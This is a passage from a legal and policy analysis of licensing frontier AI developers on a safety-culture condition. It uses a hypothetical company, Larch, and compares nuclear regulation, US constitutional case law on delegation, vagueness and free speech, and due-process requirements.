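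The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a system with more rules might be better if any of them is false. Four are that the risks of AI are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' commercial incentives differ from the public interest. These still look right in December 2026, although the difference in incentives can undermine rules as well as goals, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a goal honestly might also exploit the loopholes in a rule. A fifth assumption, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, is safe for companies worth billions but doubtful for a new lab.

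The other two are that the regulator knows less than the companies do, and that it can judge whether a safety practice is adequate more easily than it can write detailed rules. The last claim seems plausible for a test report but is less obvious for leadership, where critics object that two competent inspectors could read the same evidence differently.

Even where the assumption holds, the regulator needs information and people who can use it to make the judgement. Schuett and colleagues say regulators need new expertise urgently, along with wide powers to investigate and perhaps officials stationed permanently in developers' offices. They also think a collaborative relationship with developers is vital, but warn that the industry could capture its regulator. They point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology,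 whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

The United States does not meet these conditions now. ONR has inspectors who specialise in leadership and management, but no US agency is responsible for inspecting how AI developers are run, so none has had much reason to train such people. Relations are also poor after this year's clashes between the government and Anthropic. The September accord suggests that cooperation is possible, but a company in Anthropic's position would be unwise to tell an inspector frankly about its internal disagreements. Detailed rules therefore work badly for AI, but the United States lacks the kind of regulator that could make goals work instead. A legislature could create one, but until it did, a culture condition would leave Larch unsure what was required of it, without the discussions with a regulator that are supposed to reduce that uncertainty.

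### When guidance becomes a rule

Even when a regulator has experts and long relationships, its guidance can turn into unwritten rules. In November 2025, the economist John Fingleton reported on a review of nuclear regulation that he led for the British government. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that the safety record was excellent and the regulators were highly regarded, but that this had happened to guidance meant to help inspectors. Companies treat ONR's principles and guides as requirements because following them looks like the easiest route to approval. Some people in the industry even mistakenly say "regulatory good practice" instead of "relevant good practice", the legal term for accepted methods of controlling a risk.

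British law requires companies to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". One of Fingleton's examples is the radiation dose below which ONR, to save effort, tells inspectors they need not press for further reductions. For people living near a site, ONR starts from a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which official policy regards as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of dose, so the level works out at 0.02 millisieverts a year. That is about a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight and less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives anyway. The figure was meant as a point at which inspectors could stop, but according to Fingleton, companies and regulators treat such figures as targets, and designers spend heavily to meet them.

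Standards also rise without new evidence of danger, because the best recent plant becomes the model for the next one. When inspectors assessed a Japanese-American reactor, they cited the Sizewell B power station's 30-centimetre limit on how high loads could be lifted, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One suggested alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

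Fingleton found that companies rarely challenge a regulator's decision, because they fear delay or damage to their reputation with the people who will make the next one. Often the regulator hasn't made a decision that a company could challenge or a court could review. One company told the review that it had rejected a cheaper construction method partly because it thought the regulator would not have liked it, and the regulator said that nobody had asked. But Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment did push back over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

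These findings need some caution, because the government asked Fingleton to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper, and he did not publish the evidence behind his case studies, so that people could speak openly. Companies that want lighter regulation also had an obvious reason to supply examples of excess. Still, the pattern is plausible, and the leadership guide shows how it could begin. ONR tells inspectors not to use the five behaviours as a checklist, but also to look for a company framework "broadly consistent" with them. A cautious company would copy the guide, which is the same literal compliance that defenders of goal-based regulation blame on rules. For example, the guide recommends non-monetary rewards for safe behaviour, so Larch might start giving out safety awards every quarter, whether or not anyone there thought they helped.

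Fingleton did not propose replacing goals with detailed rules. He recommended that ministers, not regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable and direct regulators to accept any risk below the broadly acceptable level unless they have strong reasons not to. He wanted ONR to rewrite its guides so that nobody could mistake them for requirements. Many people read the law as requiring every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk, and he would change the legal test so that companies need to take only proportionate precautions. A new five-member commission would settle major or disputed decisions, and each of the main regulators would appoint someone from outside the relevant team to challenge excessive caution.

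The government accepted the recommendations in principle soon after the review appeared. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that the review had identified areas where ONR could be more ambitious and efficient. In the same document, ONR warned applicants that the government's response might change the system significantly, and promised to revise its licensing process as the changes took effect.

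Only some of these remedies would help Larch. An internal challenger could ask an inspector why five weeks was too short, and Congress could say roughly how much catastrophic risk it will tolerate. But Fingleton relies heavily on companies and regulators using cost-benefit analysis to decide when a company has done enough. Engineers can estimate what a filter costs and how much radiation it removes, but nobody can make similar estimates for a more attentive chief executive, so an inspector of leadership has no comparable basis for that decision.

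### The American retreat from "reasonably achievable"

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop an open-ended goal it has used for decades, the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", partly on the ground that the phrase is subjective. The requirement applies on top of fixed dose limits, so a plant well within those limits must still make reasonable efforts to go lower, and its managers and inspectors can disagree about what is reasonable. Fingleton noted that an earlier executive order had signalled the change.

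The case for dropping the phrase is that it sets no point at which a company has complied, as a fixed limit would. However low the dose, an inspector can ask whether it could be lower, and Fingleton's review shows how expensive that can become. The benefit of reducing very small doses is also uncertain. The standard model assumes that every dose does harm in proportion to its size, but some critics think that very small doses do none.

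The case for requiring employers to reduce doses below the legal limits is that those limits are not set at a harmless level. Britain allows a nuclear worker up to 20 thousandths of a sievert a year. On the standard model, 30 years at that dose would add about 3 percentage points to the worker's chance of dying of cancer. If the limit were the only rule, an employer could leave a worker's dose just below it even when a cheap screen would halve that dose. The international body that sets radiation standards admits that the effects of low doses are uncertain, but it and the British authorities still support the model as the best available basis for protecting people.

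The complaint about subjectivity is stronger against a culture condition than against the goal for radiation doses. Managers and inspectors who disagree about what is "reasonably achievable" can at least read the same dosimeter and see how far the dose is below the legal limit. Larch and its regulator have no such measurement for leadership. They also have no equivalent of the dose limit, which would still apply to nuclear workers if the goal were dropped. If the regulator stopped judging Larch's leaders, it would have only the model tests, which Larch had already passed.

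## Whether US law permits so open a criterion

A phrase like "reasonably achievable" can be lawful even if a regulator finds it too subjective to be useful. American courts accept very open language in the regulation of business, and a carefully drafted culture condition would probably survive most of the challenges Larch could bring. The likely exception is a free speech challenge. If releasing an AI model counts as expression, a licence that depends on an official's impression of the company's leaders may well be unconstitutional.

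### Congress has to grant the power openly

Larch would first argue that Congress never gave the regulator this power. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to find the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency took "system" to include moving the country's electricity from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a question of such economic and political importance.

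Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are certain that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Both work for organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk and favour restrictions on dangerous models, so they had every reason to look for an existing power, but they found none. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't enforce them, and the Defense Production Act is meant to secure military supplies, which is nearly the opposite of withholding a product. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reaches the same view of the June executive order, arguing that the courts would have stopped the White House at once if it had made its vetting of models compulsory without a statute.

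A general safety statute might not be enough either. Suppose Congress required developers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent catastrophe, as the Senate negotiators discussed. A regulator that refused Larch's licence over two resignations and a shorter test schedule would be relying on a broad reading of that phrase. Larch could argue that Congress meant testing and security, not culture, and it would have a decent chance of winning. Anyone who wants culture to be a ground for refusal should therefore get Congress to list it as one.

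Even then, the regulator could not decide alone what the word covers. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now work out the meaning themselves, though they may still give weight to the agency's reading. Mark and Scher write that thorough consideration, sound reasoning and consistency over time add to that weight. Judges would therefore give little weight to a regulator's guidance if its idea of safety culture changed with each review.

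However, the Court also accepted that Congress may leave a judgement to an agency, for example by using a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then mostly checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A statute that required a culture "the agency finds adequate" would probably have this effect. But Congress can protect the regulator from second-guessing in this way only by being open about how much discretion it is handing over, and Larch's next argument starts from that openness.

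### How much Congress can hand over

Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Since 1928 the courts have asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and have nearly always found that it did. The Harvard Law Review's comment on last year's main case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the president ban shipments of oil but gave no standard for when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of fair competition for the whole economy, with little guidance beyond the goal of recovery.

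The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount from telecoms companies and set no maximum. The challengers argued that the law needed a numerical limit. The Court replied that such a limit might give no guidance at all, as with a law allowing the FCC to raise anything up to $5 trillion. Critics who want numerical thresholds for AI may be right as a matter of policy, but the Constitution's limits on delegating legislative power don't require them.

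The Court read "sufficient" as setting both a floor and a ceiling, which suggests how a judge might treat "adequate safety culture". If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, he hasn't followed your instructions. By the same reasoning, a regulator limited to "adequate" could not demand perfection from Larch. The Court then determined what the money had to be sufficient for by looking elsewhere in the statute, which limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. A licensing statute would likewise need to specify what a safety culture must be adequate for, because a culture adequate to prevent mass deaths is very different from one adequate to prevent every embarrassing mistake.

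An older case, *NBC v. United States* (1943), should encourage drafters. Radio networks argued that "public interest, convenience, or necessity" was no standard at all for licensing stations. The Court disagreed because the broadcasting law's purpose and other requirements made the phrase definite enough. A culture condition in a law about catastrophic risk would be at least as definite as "public interest".

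There are two reasons for caution. First, the Supreme Court repeated last year that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power affects the entire national economy than when it concerns a narrow matter such as the definition of a country grain elevator. The power to stop a frontier developer is much closer to the first. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, says lower courts may develop this principle, along with the need for statutory context, as a limit, because all three main opinions in the case emphasised both. Second, four justices signalled in 2019 that they would like a stricter doctrine, although the Court has not yet adopted one.

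Larch would probably lose on this ground. Congress could easily make its position safer still by stating what harm the culture must be adequate to prevent. It should be more careful about private verifiers. In the telecoms case, the Court saw no improper delegation where a private company prepared the financial projections and submitted them to the FCC for approval. A verifier whose verdict on Larch's leaders took effect without any official's approval would be much harder to defend.

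### Vague, but probably not too vague

The constitutional guarantee of due process prohibits vague laws. Under the usual statement of the rule, from *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a law must give fair warning and must not leave officials to make basic policy case by case. These requirements match the critics' complaints about notice and about the two inspectors. The case itself helps the critics less, because the Court upheld a law against noise that disturbed or tended to disturb a school in session, remarking that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language.

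Courts tolerate even more vagueness when the law regulates business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the rule. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that businesses plan ahead, so they can be expected to read the law and ask officials what it means. Vagueness also matters less when the penalty is civil. A company that challenges a business regulation before anyone has applied it must show that the regulation is vague in every application.

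Larch could not show that, because a chief executive who orders staff to fake a test result has clearly damaged the company's safety culture. This point is less decisive than it used to be, since the Court said in a 2015 criminal case, *Johnson v. United States*, that a law can be void for vagueness even if it clearly covers some conduct. Larch would still do better to argue that the condition gave no fair warning to a company in its own position.

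A developer challenging the criterion would cite *FCC v. Fox* (2012). Broadcasters had aired a few isolated swear words at awards ceremonies and several seconds of nudity in a police drama. In 2004 the FCC announced that even a fleeting expletive could break its indecency rules, and it then found that these earlier broadcasts had broken them. The Supreme Court set the findings aside because the FCC had not given the broadcasters fair notice. It did not decide whether the indecency policy was too vague.

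If the regulator had renewed several licences for developers with five-week test periods and then refused Larch's without warning, Larch would have a strong case under *Fox*. Its case would be weaker if the regulator had never taken a position on test periods, because Larch could not say that the regulator had changed the rules. Even if Larch won, the court would only throw out the refusal, and the regulator could announce its view of five-week testing and apply it next time.

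Larch's lawyers might also hope for a change in the law. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that civil laws deserve the same strict test as criminal ones, citing the loss of a professional licence as an example of a harsh civil penalty. A majority has not adopted his view. But even under *Hoffman Estates*, courts apply a stricter test when a vague law threatens free speech.

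### If releasing a model is a form of speech

Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get a permit from the mayor each year before putting newspaper boxes on the pavement. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing, but any reason would do, and he could add whatever conditions he thought necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck the law down, although the newspaper had never applied for a permit and nobody had shown that the mayor would abuse his power. The Court reasoned that a publisher who needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him, and that it would be hard to prove he had refused a permit for a bad reason.

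This is the critics' political argument, and courts already accept it for licences that govern speech. The newspaper did not have to show that the wording was vague in every application. Larch is in a similar position, since every two years it must reapply to officials whom its executives may have criticised.

The rule applies only to licences closely connected with expression. It doesn't cover a building permit for a newspaper's offices, because an official who issues permits to everyone who builds has little opportunity to censor the news. Whether the rule covers an AI licence therefore depends on whether that licence is more like a permit for newspaper boxes or a building permit.

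Mark and Scher consider First Amendment protection separately for each part of an AI system. They think the algorithms used to train and run a model are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. The weights, the enormous set of numbers that training produces, probably aren't protected, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them one by one. The text a model produces is probably protected as the speech of the person using it, partly because listeners have rights too, but not as the speech of the model.

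If a regulator refuses Larch a licence to release its model, it stops millions of people from using the model to write and read things. A court concerned about those people could treat the refusal as a restraint on speech, even if the model's weights had no protection themselves. A licence to train a model would be safer on this point than a licence to release one, because training is further from anything people say or hear.

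The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court held that the code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, at least for source code that people can read. It also ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional, partly because officials could refuse whatever they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. "Adequate safety culture" is at least as loose a standard. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* doesn't bind any court today.

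The government has won most of the later cases. Mark and Scher cite courts that upheld limits on software for simulating nuclear reactions, programs that break the copy protection on films, and digital files for making guns. The judges disagreed about whether code is speech, but they accepted that the government had good reason to regulate what the code does. There is very little law on the output of AI models. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court had not ruled on software or AI output when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, and they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

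### What a speech licence must contain

Mark and Scher believe that AI licensing could survive even so. They set out four conditions for a valid licensing scheme that affects speech:

1. The law gives clear standards for approving or refusing a licence.
2. The agency decides promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

The last three conditions come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film for a long time while its exhibitor fought them in court. The fourth condition may be less strict than Mark and Scher suggest. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices in the lead opinion would not have required a city to go to court to defend refusing a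 business licence, because an applicant whose livelihood depends on the licence has plenty of reason to sue. Larch would have much the same reason.

Congress can meet the last three conditions with deadlines and procedures, but the first is difficult because it requires a clear standard, which deadlines cannot supply. Mark and Scher are optimistic about meeting it because they have in mind licences for models, which regulators would grant or refuse based on safety test results. They do not discuss licences that depend on the quality of management. "Leadership does not consistently put safety before release dates" is not a clear standard by any ordinary reading.

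The government might argue that a culture condition has nothing to do with the content of anyone's speech. Mark and Scher note that such neutral rules don't need the *Freedman* safeguards, and cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks. But the Court in *Thomas* still required standards definite enough to guide the official and to let a judge review the decision. It upheld Chicago's ordinance because the ordinance listed thirteen grounds for refusal. If the culture condition were neutral, Larch's regulator would have fewer procedural duties but would still need definite criteria.

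If a court decided that the licence did regulate content, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the compelling reason. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from teaching terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully, and the government did not have to prove an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would cover AI that helps people make biological weapons, and possibly the more speculative danger of losing control of an AI system.

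The requirement that a restriction be narrowly drawn is harder for a culture condition to meet than for model tests. A regulator that finds dangerous biological knowledge in one model can block just that model, but refusing Larch a licence because of its managers blocks every model Larch makes, including those that passed every test. The government would have to explain why a smaller measure, such as requiring eight weeks of testing, would not have been enough.

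Under *Lakewood*, however, a binding interpretation or a well-established practice can supply limits on an official's discretion that the statute leaves out. The long American history of licensing on "character" shows how this can happen and how it changes the original criterion.

### How "character" became a test of honesty

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require whatever information it needs to judge an applicant's "character". In *Georgia Power Company* (1993), the commission's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board noted that the commission had still not defined the word by regulation. The word's meaning came from disputes over three power stations.

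One was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where an accident in March 1979 destroyed the second of two reactors. The first was undamaged and already shut for refuelling, but the NRC ordered it to stay shut until the company showed it could run the plant safely. The NRC's *Metropolitan Edison Company* (1985) recounts what followed. The hearings took more than 155 days. Investigators looked into cheating by operators on their licence examinations, and a former operator reported that staff at the damaged reactor had falsified records of leaks before the accident. The company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the records and did not contest six others.

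The commission nevertheless allowed the restart in May 1985. By then a new company, GPU Nuclear, ran the plant. It had replaced its president, appointed three outside directors to a committee on nuclear safety, and agreed to keep almost everyone who had operated the damaged reactor away from the other one. The NRC's staff concluded that they would probably have opposed a restart if they had known earlier about the old company's behaviour, but that the new company's record outweighed it. One commissioner, James Asselstine, called the changes "Band-Aid, short-term fixes" that left the problems of "corporate character" in place, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, replied that the company had corrected the management faults of 1979.

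The commission used the case to explain what it means by character. It asks for reasonable assurance that the company has enough character to run the plant safely and within the rules. The evidence must have a rational connection to safe operation. The qualities that matter are candour, truthfulness, willingness to obey the regulator's requirements, and acceptance of responsibility for protecting the public. Officials should look at the whole pattern of behaviour, including what the company did to put things right, rather than judge a single act in isolation.

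The South Texas plant case concerned whether a company could be unfit because it had failed to supervise its contractor. A memorandum by the NRC's staff records that the commission, after finding serious faults in the construction work, ordered a hearing on the company's "managerial competence and corporate character". The commission reasoned that licensing is largely a prediction, and that it could not ignore an applicant that had given up responsibility for the work or stopped keeping track of it. This is the closest the cases come to safety culture. But the inquiry was slow. In 1985, more than four years after the order, an appeal board quoted in Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power's *Motion for Reconsideration* still could not rule on the company's fitness because the evidence on character was incomplete. The company had meanwhile replaced the contractor, and the plant eventually got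 its licences.

The third dispute arose when Georgia Power asked to transfer operation of its Vogtle plant to a sister company, Southern Nuclear. Allen Mosbaugh, a former manager at the plant who had secretly taped his colleagues, objected. He alleged that senior people had given the NRC false figures about the reliability of an emergency generator. He also complained that the new organisation had replaced a "conservative" attitude to operations with a more "risk taking" one, which is almost exactly the concern of a culture condition. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board recorded this second complaint, but agreed to hear his case against Southern Nuclear because of the alleged false statements and an alleged secret transfer of control. The board said that if he proved these, it might refuse the transfer or require changes of personnel.

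Mosbaugh and a colleague also petitioned the commission directly, asking whether the current managers had the character and "commitment to safety" to run a nuclear plant, according to the Federal Register (1997). In a partial decision, the NRC found several violations of its rules, but nothing in the issues it had decided called the company's character into question. Southern Nuclear took over the plant and still runs it.

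The NRC made these rulings itself and had no reason to ask whether Congress could constitutionally use such an open word. The cases also concern running a reactor, which is not speech. Supporters of a culture condition can fairly cite them as proof that officials can work with the word for decades. But the NRC gave weight mostly to evidence of lying, cheating and broken rules, and in all three disputes the plant ended up running. Larch has not lied to anyone. Under the NRC's test, its regulator would have to show that cutting three weeks of testing amounted to refusing responsibility for the public's safety, which the evidence hardly supports.

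Admission to the legal profession is a better guide to what the Constitution allows, because the Supreme Court has reviewed it in cases where free speech was at stake. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), New Mexico would not let a man take the bar examination, mainly because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The Court held that a state may require good moral character, but that the requirement must be rationally connected to the applicant's fitness to practise law. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar*, decided the same day, it ruled for another applicant with suspected Communist ties and warned that "good moral character" is unusually ambiguous and tends to reflect the prejudices of whoever defines it.

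California then refused Raphael Konigsberg again, this time because he would not answer questions about Communist membership, and in 1961 the Court upheld the refusal by five votes to four. The Court never struck down the phrase itself. When law students challenged New York's version in 1971, the Court upheld it partly because long use had narrowed it to dishonourable conduct relevant to legal practice. An AI regulator's criterion would have no such history, so the first few developers would be judged under it before anyone had narrowed it.

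Broadcasting law also makes character a qualification for a licence, and the FCC narrowed that criterion itself. The commission had once considered a wide range of bad behaviour, but in 1986 it announced that it would generally look only at specific kinds of misconduct: breaking broadcasting law or its own rules, deceiving the commission, fraud against other government bodies, crimes of dishonesty, and certain violations of competition law. For misconduct outside broadcasting, it would normally wait until a court or another agency had made a finding. It later added all serious crimes to the list.

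So officials made "character" workable largely by reducing it to honesty and obedience to the law. Narrowing a culture condition in the same way would avoid most of its legal problems, but it would miss the companies that most worry the condition's supporters, those that are honest and law-abiding but take too many risks.

### Three ways to write the condition

Congress could put the condition that cost Larch its licence in any of these forms:

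1. The agency may refuse to renew a licence if the developer lacks an adequate safety culture.
2. The agency may refuse to renew a licence if the developer's management practices create an unreasonable danger of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It may rely only on documented decisions since the last review, such as overruling safety staff without written reasons, concealing test results, or leaving a fault uncorrected after a written warning. It may not consider public statements or the opinions a model expresses.
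3. A developer must complete every test in its published plan before releasing a model, obtain its safety chief's signature for any change to the plan, report failed tests to its board within seven days, and answer the agency's questions truthfully. The agency may refuse renewal for serious or repeated breaches.

| Legal test | Draft 1: adequate culture | Draft 2: danger shown by decisions | Draft 3: required conduct |
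|---|---|---|---|
| Clear authority from Congress | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Intelligible principle | Probably passes if the rest of the law states a purpose | Passes | Passes easily |
| Vagueness | Probably survives, but individual refusals are open to attack | Probably survives | Survives |
| Free speech, if it applies | Probably fails | Uncertain | Best chance of surviving |

The first draft is much safer from legal challenge than critics tend to assume, as long as AI licensing counts as ordinary business regulation. If licensing counts as regulation of speech, the draft has roughly the same defect as the Lakewood permit, and a developer could challenge it in court before the regulator had refused anyone a license.

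The second draft has a reasonable chance even then. One of Chicago's thirteen grounds for refusing a park permit was that an event would present an unreasonable danger to health or safety, and the Supreme Court thought the list specific enough. But a court might not accept the comparison, because an official predicting a catastrophe from the way a company treats its safety staff has much less to go on than one considering the route, date and crowd of a planned rally. Under the draft, the researchers' departures would not count in Larch's case, because they were not decisions by management. The interviews would count only if they led the regulator to documents. The refusal would then depend on whether managers had shortened the testing against the advice of their own safety staff, and whether that was dangerous enough.

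Under the third draft, the regulator would check only whether the safety chief had signed, so Larch would keep its licence even if she signed everything managers gave her. The list would also go out of date, and rewriting it would be slow whether Congress or the agency did it. Mark and Scher calculate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process.

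A legislature that wants officials to judge leadership should choose the second draft over the first, because the second gives up little except weak evidence. It could also enact the third draft, with a clause that keeps the list of required conduct in force if a court strikes down the rest.

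## What hearing, reasons and appeal a developer would get

Whichever draft Congress enacted, Larch would want to read the interview notes and answer them before it lost its licence. US law would probably give it some chance to answer, a written explanation of the decision, and review of that explanation by a judge. But nobody outside the regulator would decide afresh whether Larch's leaders were careful enough. Some of these protections also weaken as the culture condition gets looser.

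### Whether Larch has anything to lose

To demand fair procedure under the Constitution, Larch must first show that it has a protected interest in its licence. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) is an awkward precedent for it. David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract, which the university let run out without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him neither a reason nor a hearing, because he had hoped to be rehired but had no legitimate claim to the job once the year was over.

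Larch's licence also runs out, after two years. If the regulator tried to withdraw it in the ninth month, Larch would clearly have a protected interest. Whether Larch has one at renewal depends on how Congress wrote the statute. If the regulator must renew unless it finds certain faults, Larch can claim renewal as a right when those faults are absent. If the regulator may renew when it is satisfied with the leadership, Larch's position is much closer to Roth's. The Court confirmed in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that people have no entitlement to a benefit that officials can grant or deny at their discretion.

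A loose culture condition therefore leaves Larch unsure what to do and weakens the company's claim to a hearing when an official decides it has done the wrong thing.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to let AI licences lapse unless developers renew them in time, because an indefinite licence would create an indefinite entitlement. Automatic expiry is sensible enough for a licence that depends on test results, which the regulator and the developer can both read. But if the licence had a culture condition, a regulator could avoid an awkward hearing by waiting for the licence to expire.

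A company applying for its first licence has even less protection. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Court remarked that it had never recognised a protected claim for people applying for a benefit, as opposed to those already receiving it. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet. But they warn that a developer might claim one based on the money it spent on design before training, and they want the law to specify when the entitlement starts.

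An applicant did better in *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), a case about character. New York had refused to admit Nicholas Willner to the bar, and he believed this was partly because of hostile statements from people he had never been able to question. The Court held that he was entitled to a hearing and a chance to confront his accusers. A new AI developer would cite this, but Willner was an individual shut out of his profession, and a court might well see less need to protect a company that wants to enter a market.

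### How much of a hearing

Suppose the statute does give Larch a protected interest. Courts then decide how much procedure is due by weighing three things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. how much the decision matters to the person affected;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. what the government is trying to achieve, and what the safeguard would cost it.

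George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file. The Court held that the government could stop the payments before giving him a full hearing, partly because decisions about disability benefits usually rest on routine reports from doctors. It contrasted these with decisions that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

Larch's case belongs mostly in the second group. The licence is essential to its business, and the risk of a mistake is considerable because the regulator is relying on what several employees said about pressure and on a guess about why two researchers left. Showing Larch the notes would cost little, but the regulator could lose its sources, since employees will say less if they expect their managers to read their comments. Deleting the names gives limited protection when a safety team has a dozen members who all know each other's opinions.

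A court would probably require the regulator to give Larch a summary of the allegations, as much of the interview notes as it could release without identifying anyone, and time to reply to an official who had not run the inspection. The court might not let Larch cross-examine its own staff. The regulator could avoid much of the difficulty by using interviews to work out where to look for documents, as British nuclear inspectors can.

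The hearing must also deal with the right question. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident unless he put up money to cover the damage claimed. One such driver, a clergyman who needed his car to reach his rural congregations, said that a child had cycled into the side of it. The state would not consider whether he was to blame. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to find a reasonable possibility that he was liable before suspending his licence.

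By the same logic, Larch's regulator could not limit the hearing to whether testing fell to five weeks, which nobody disputes, and refuse to consider the new software. Mark and Scher think *Bell* may entitle an AI company to a hearing on its level of fault before it loses a licence, though they are unsure how the case applies when a licence depends on something other than liability. A culture condition is closer to fault than most licence criteria, because a regulator that finds a breach is blaming the people in charge.

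In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court let Chicago do this in 1908 when it seized food it considered rotten from a cold store, and has also allowed it for collecting taxes and for seizing enemy property in wartime. Mark and Scher reason that an uncontrollable AI system is far more dangerous than bad food, so a court would probably let the government suspend a model at once. This seems right for a model that is helping someone build a weapon. Urgency is a poor excuse in Larch's case, because a regulator that has spent months interviewing employees can wait two weeks for a reply. Even after a real emergency, the hearing must be held soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer before hearing him, but found the suspension unconstitutional because the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards.

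Mark and Scher conclude that due process concerns about AI licensing are "negligible". For licences based on model tests, they are probably right that a competent legislature can meet the requirements without much trouble. They underestimate the problem if officials are to judge management, because most of the evidence would then be people's accounts of each other, the kind of evidence that hearings are best at testing.

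### The warning letter and the comment period

Larch would get more help from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. Section 558(c) requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue, and a chance to show or achieve compliance, before it begins proceedings to withdraw or suspend the licence. This is very close to the warning that would have answered Larch's complaint about notice.

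The protection has two large gaps. First, it doesn't apply if the company acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action, which an AI regulator could claim fairly often. Second, it covers withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment, but doesn't mention refusal to renew. If Larch applies for renewal on time, though, it keeps its existing licence until the agency decides, even if that is months after the licence was due to expire. Congress could close the second gap with one sentence requiring the same warning before a refusal to renew.

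Larch might still struggle to "achieve compliance" with a culture condition, because although it can lengthen a test schedule, it can't make two researchers come back. A regulator that took the duty seriously would have to turn its unease about the leadership into a specific demand that the company could meet.

The Act also entitles Larch to a brief statement of the grounds for refusal, but not to anything like a trial. Larch would normally get a trial-like hearing only if Congress required a decision "on the record" after a hearing. That wording would require sworn evidence and a presiding official with some independence from the investigators. Without it, the regulator could decide from written submissions alone, unless the Constitution required more.

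Procedure also matters before any dispute with Larch arises. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. Mark and Scher expect models to change faster than the rules, so they want the licensing agency exempted from this process and from the Paperwork Reduction Act. That law requires an agency to get White House approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people, and it could easily cover a routine survey of safety staff at licensed developers.

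Critics of the present informal system want more procedure. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, the Center for American Progress calls for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override any restriction on a model. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but worries that secret rules could let an administration give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. An override would be a weak safeguard against this because, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto.

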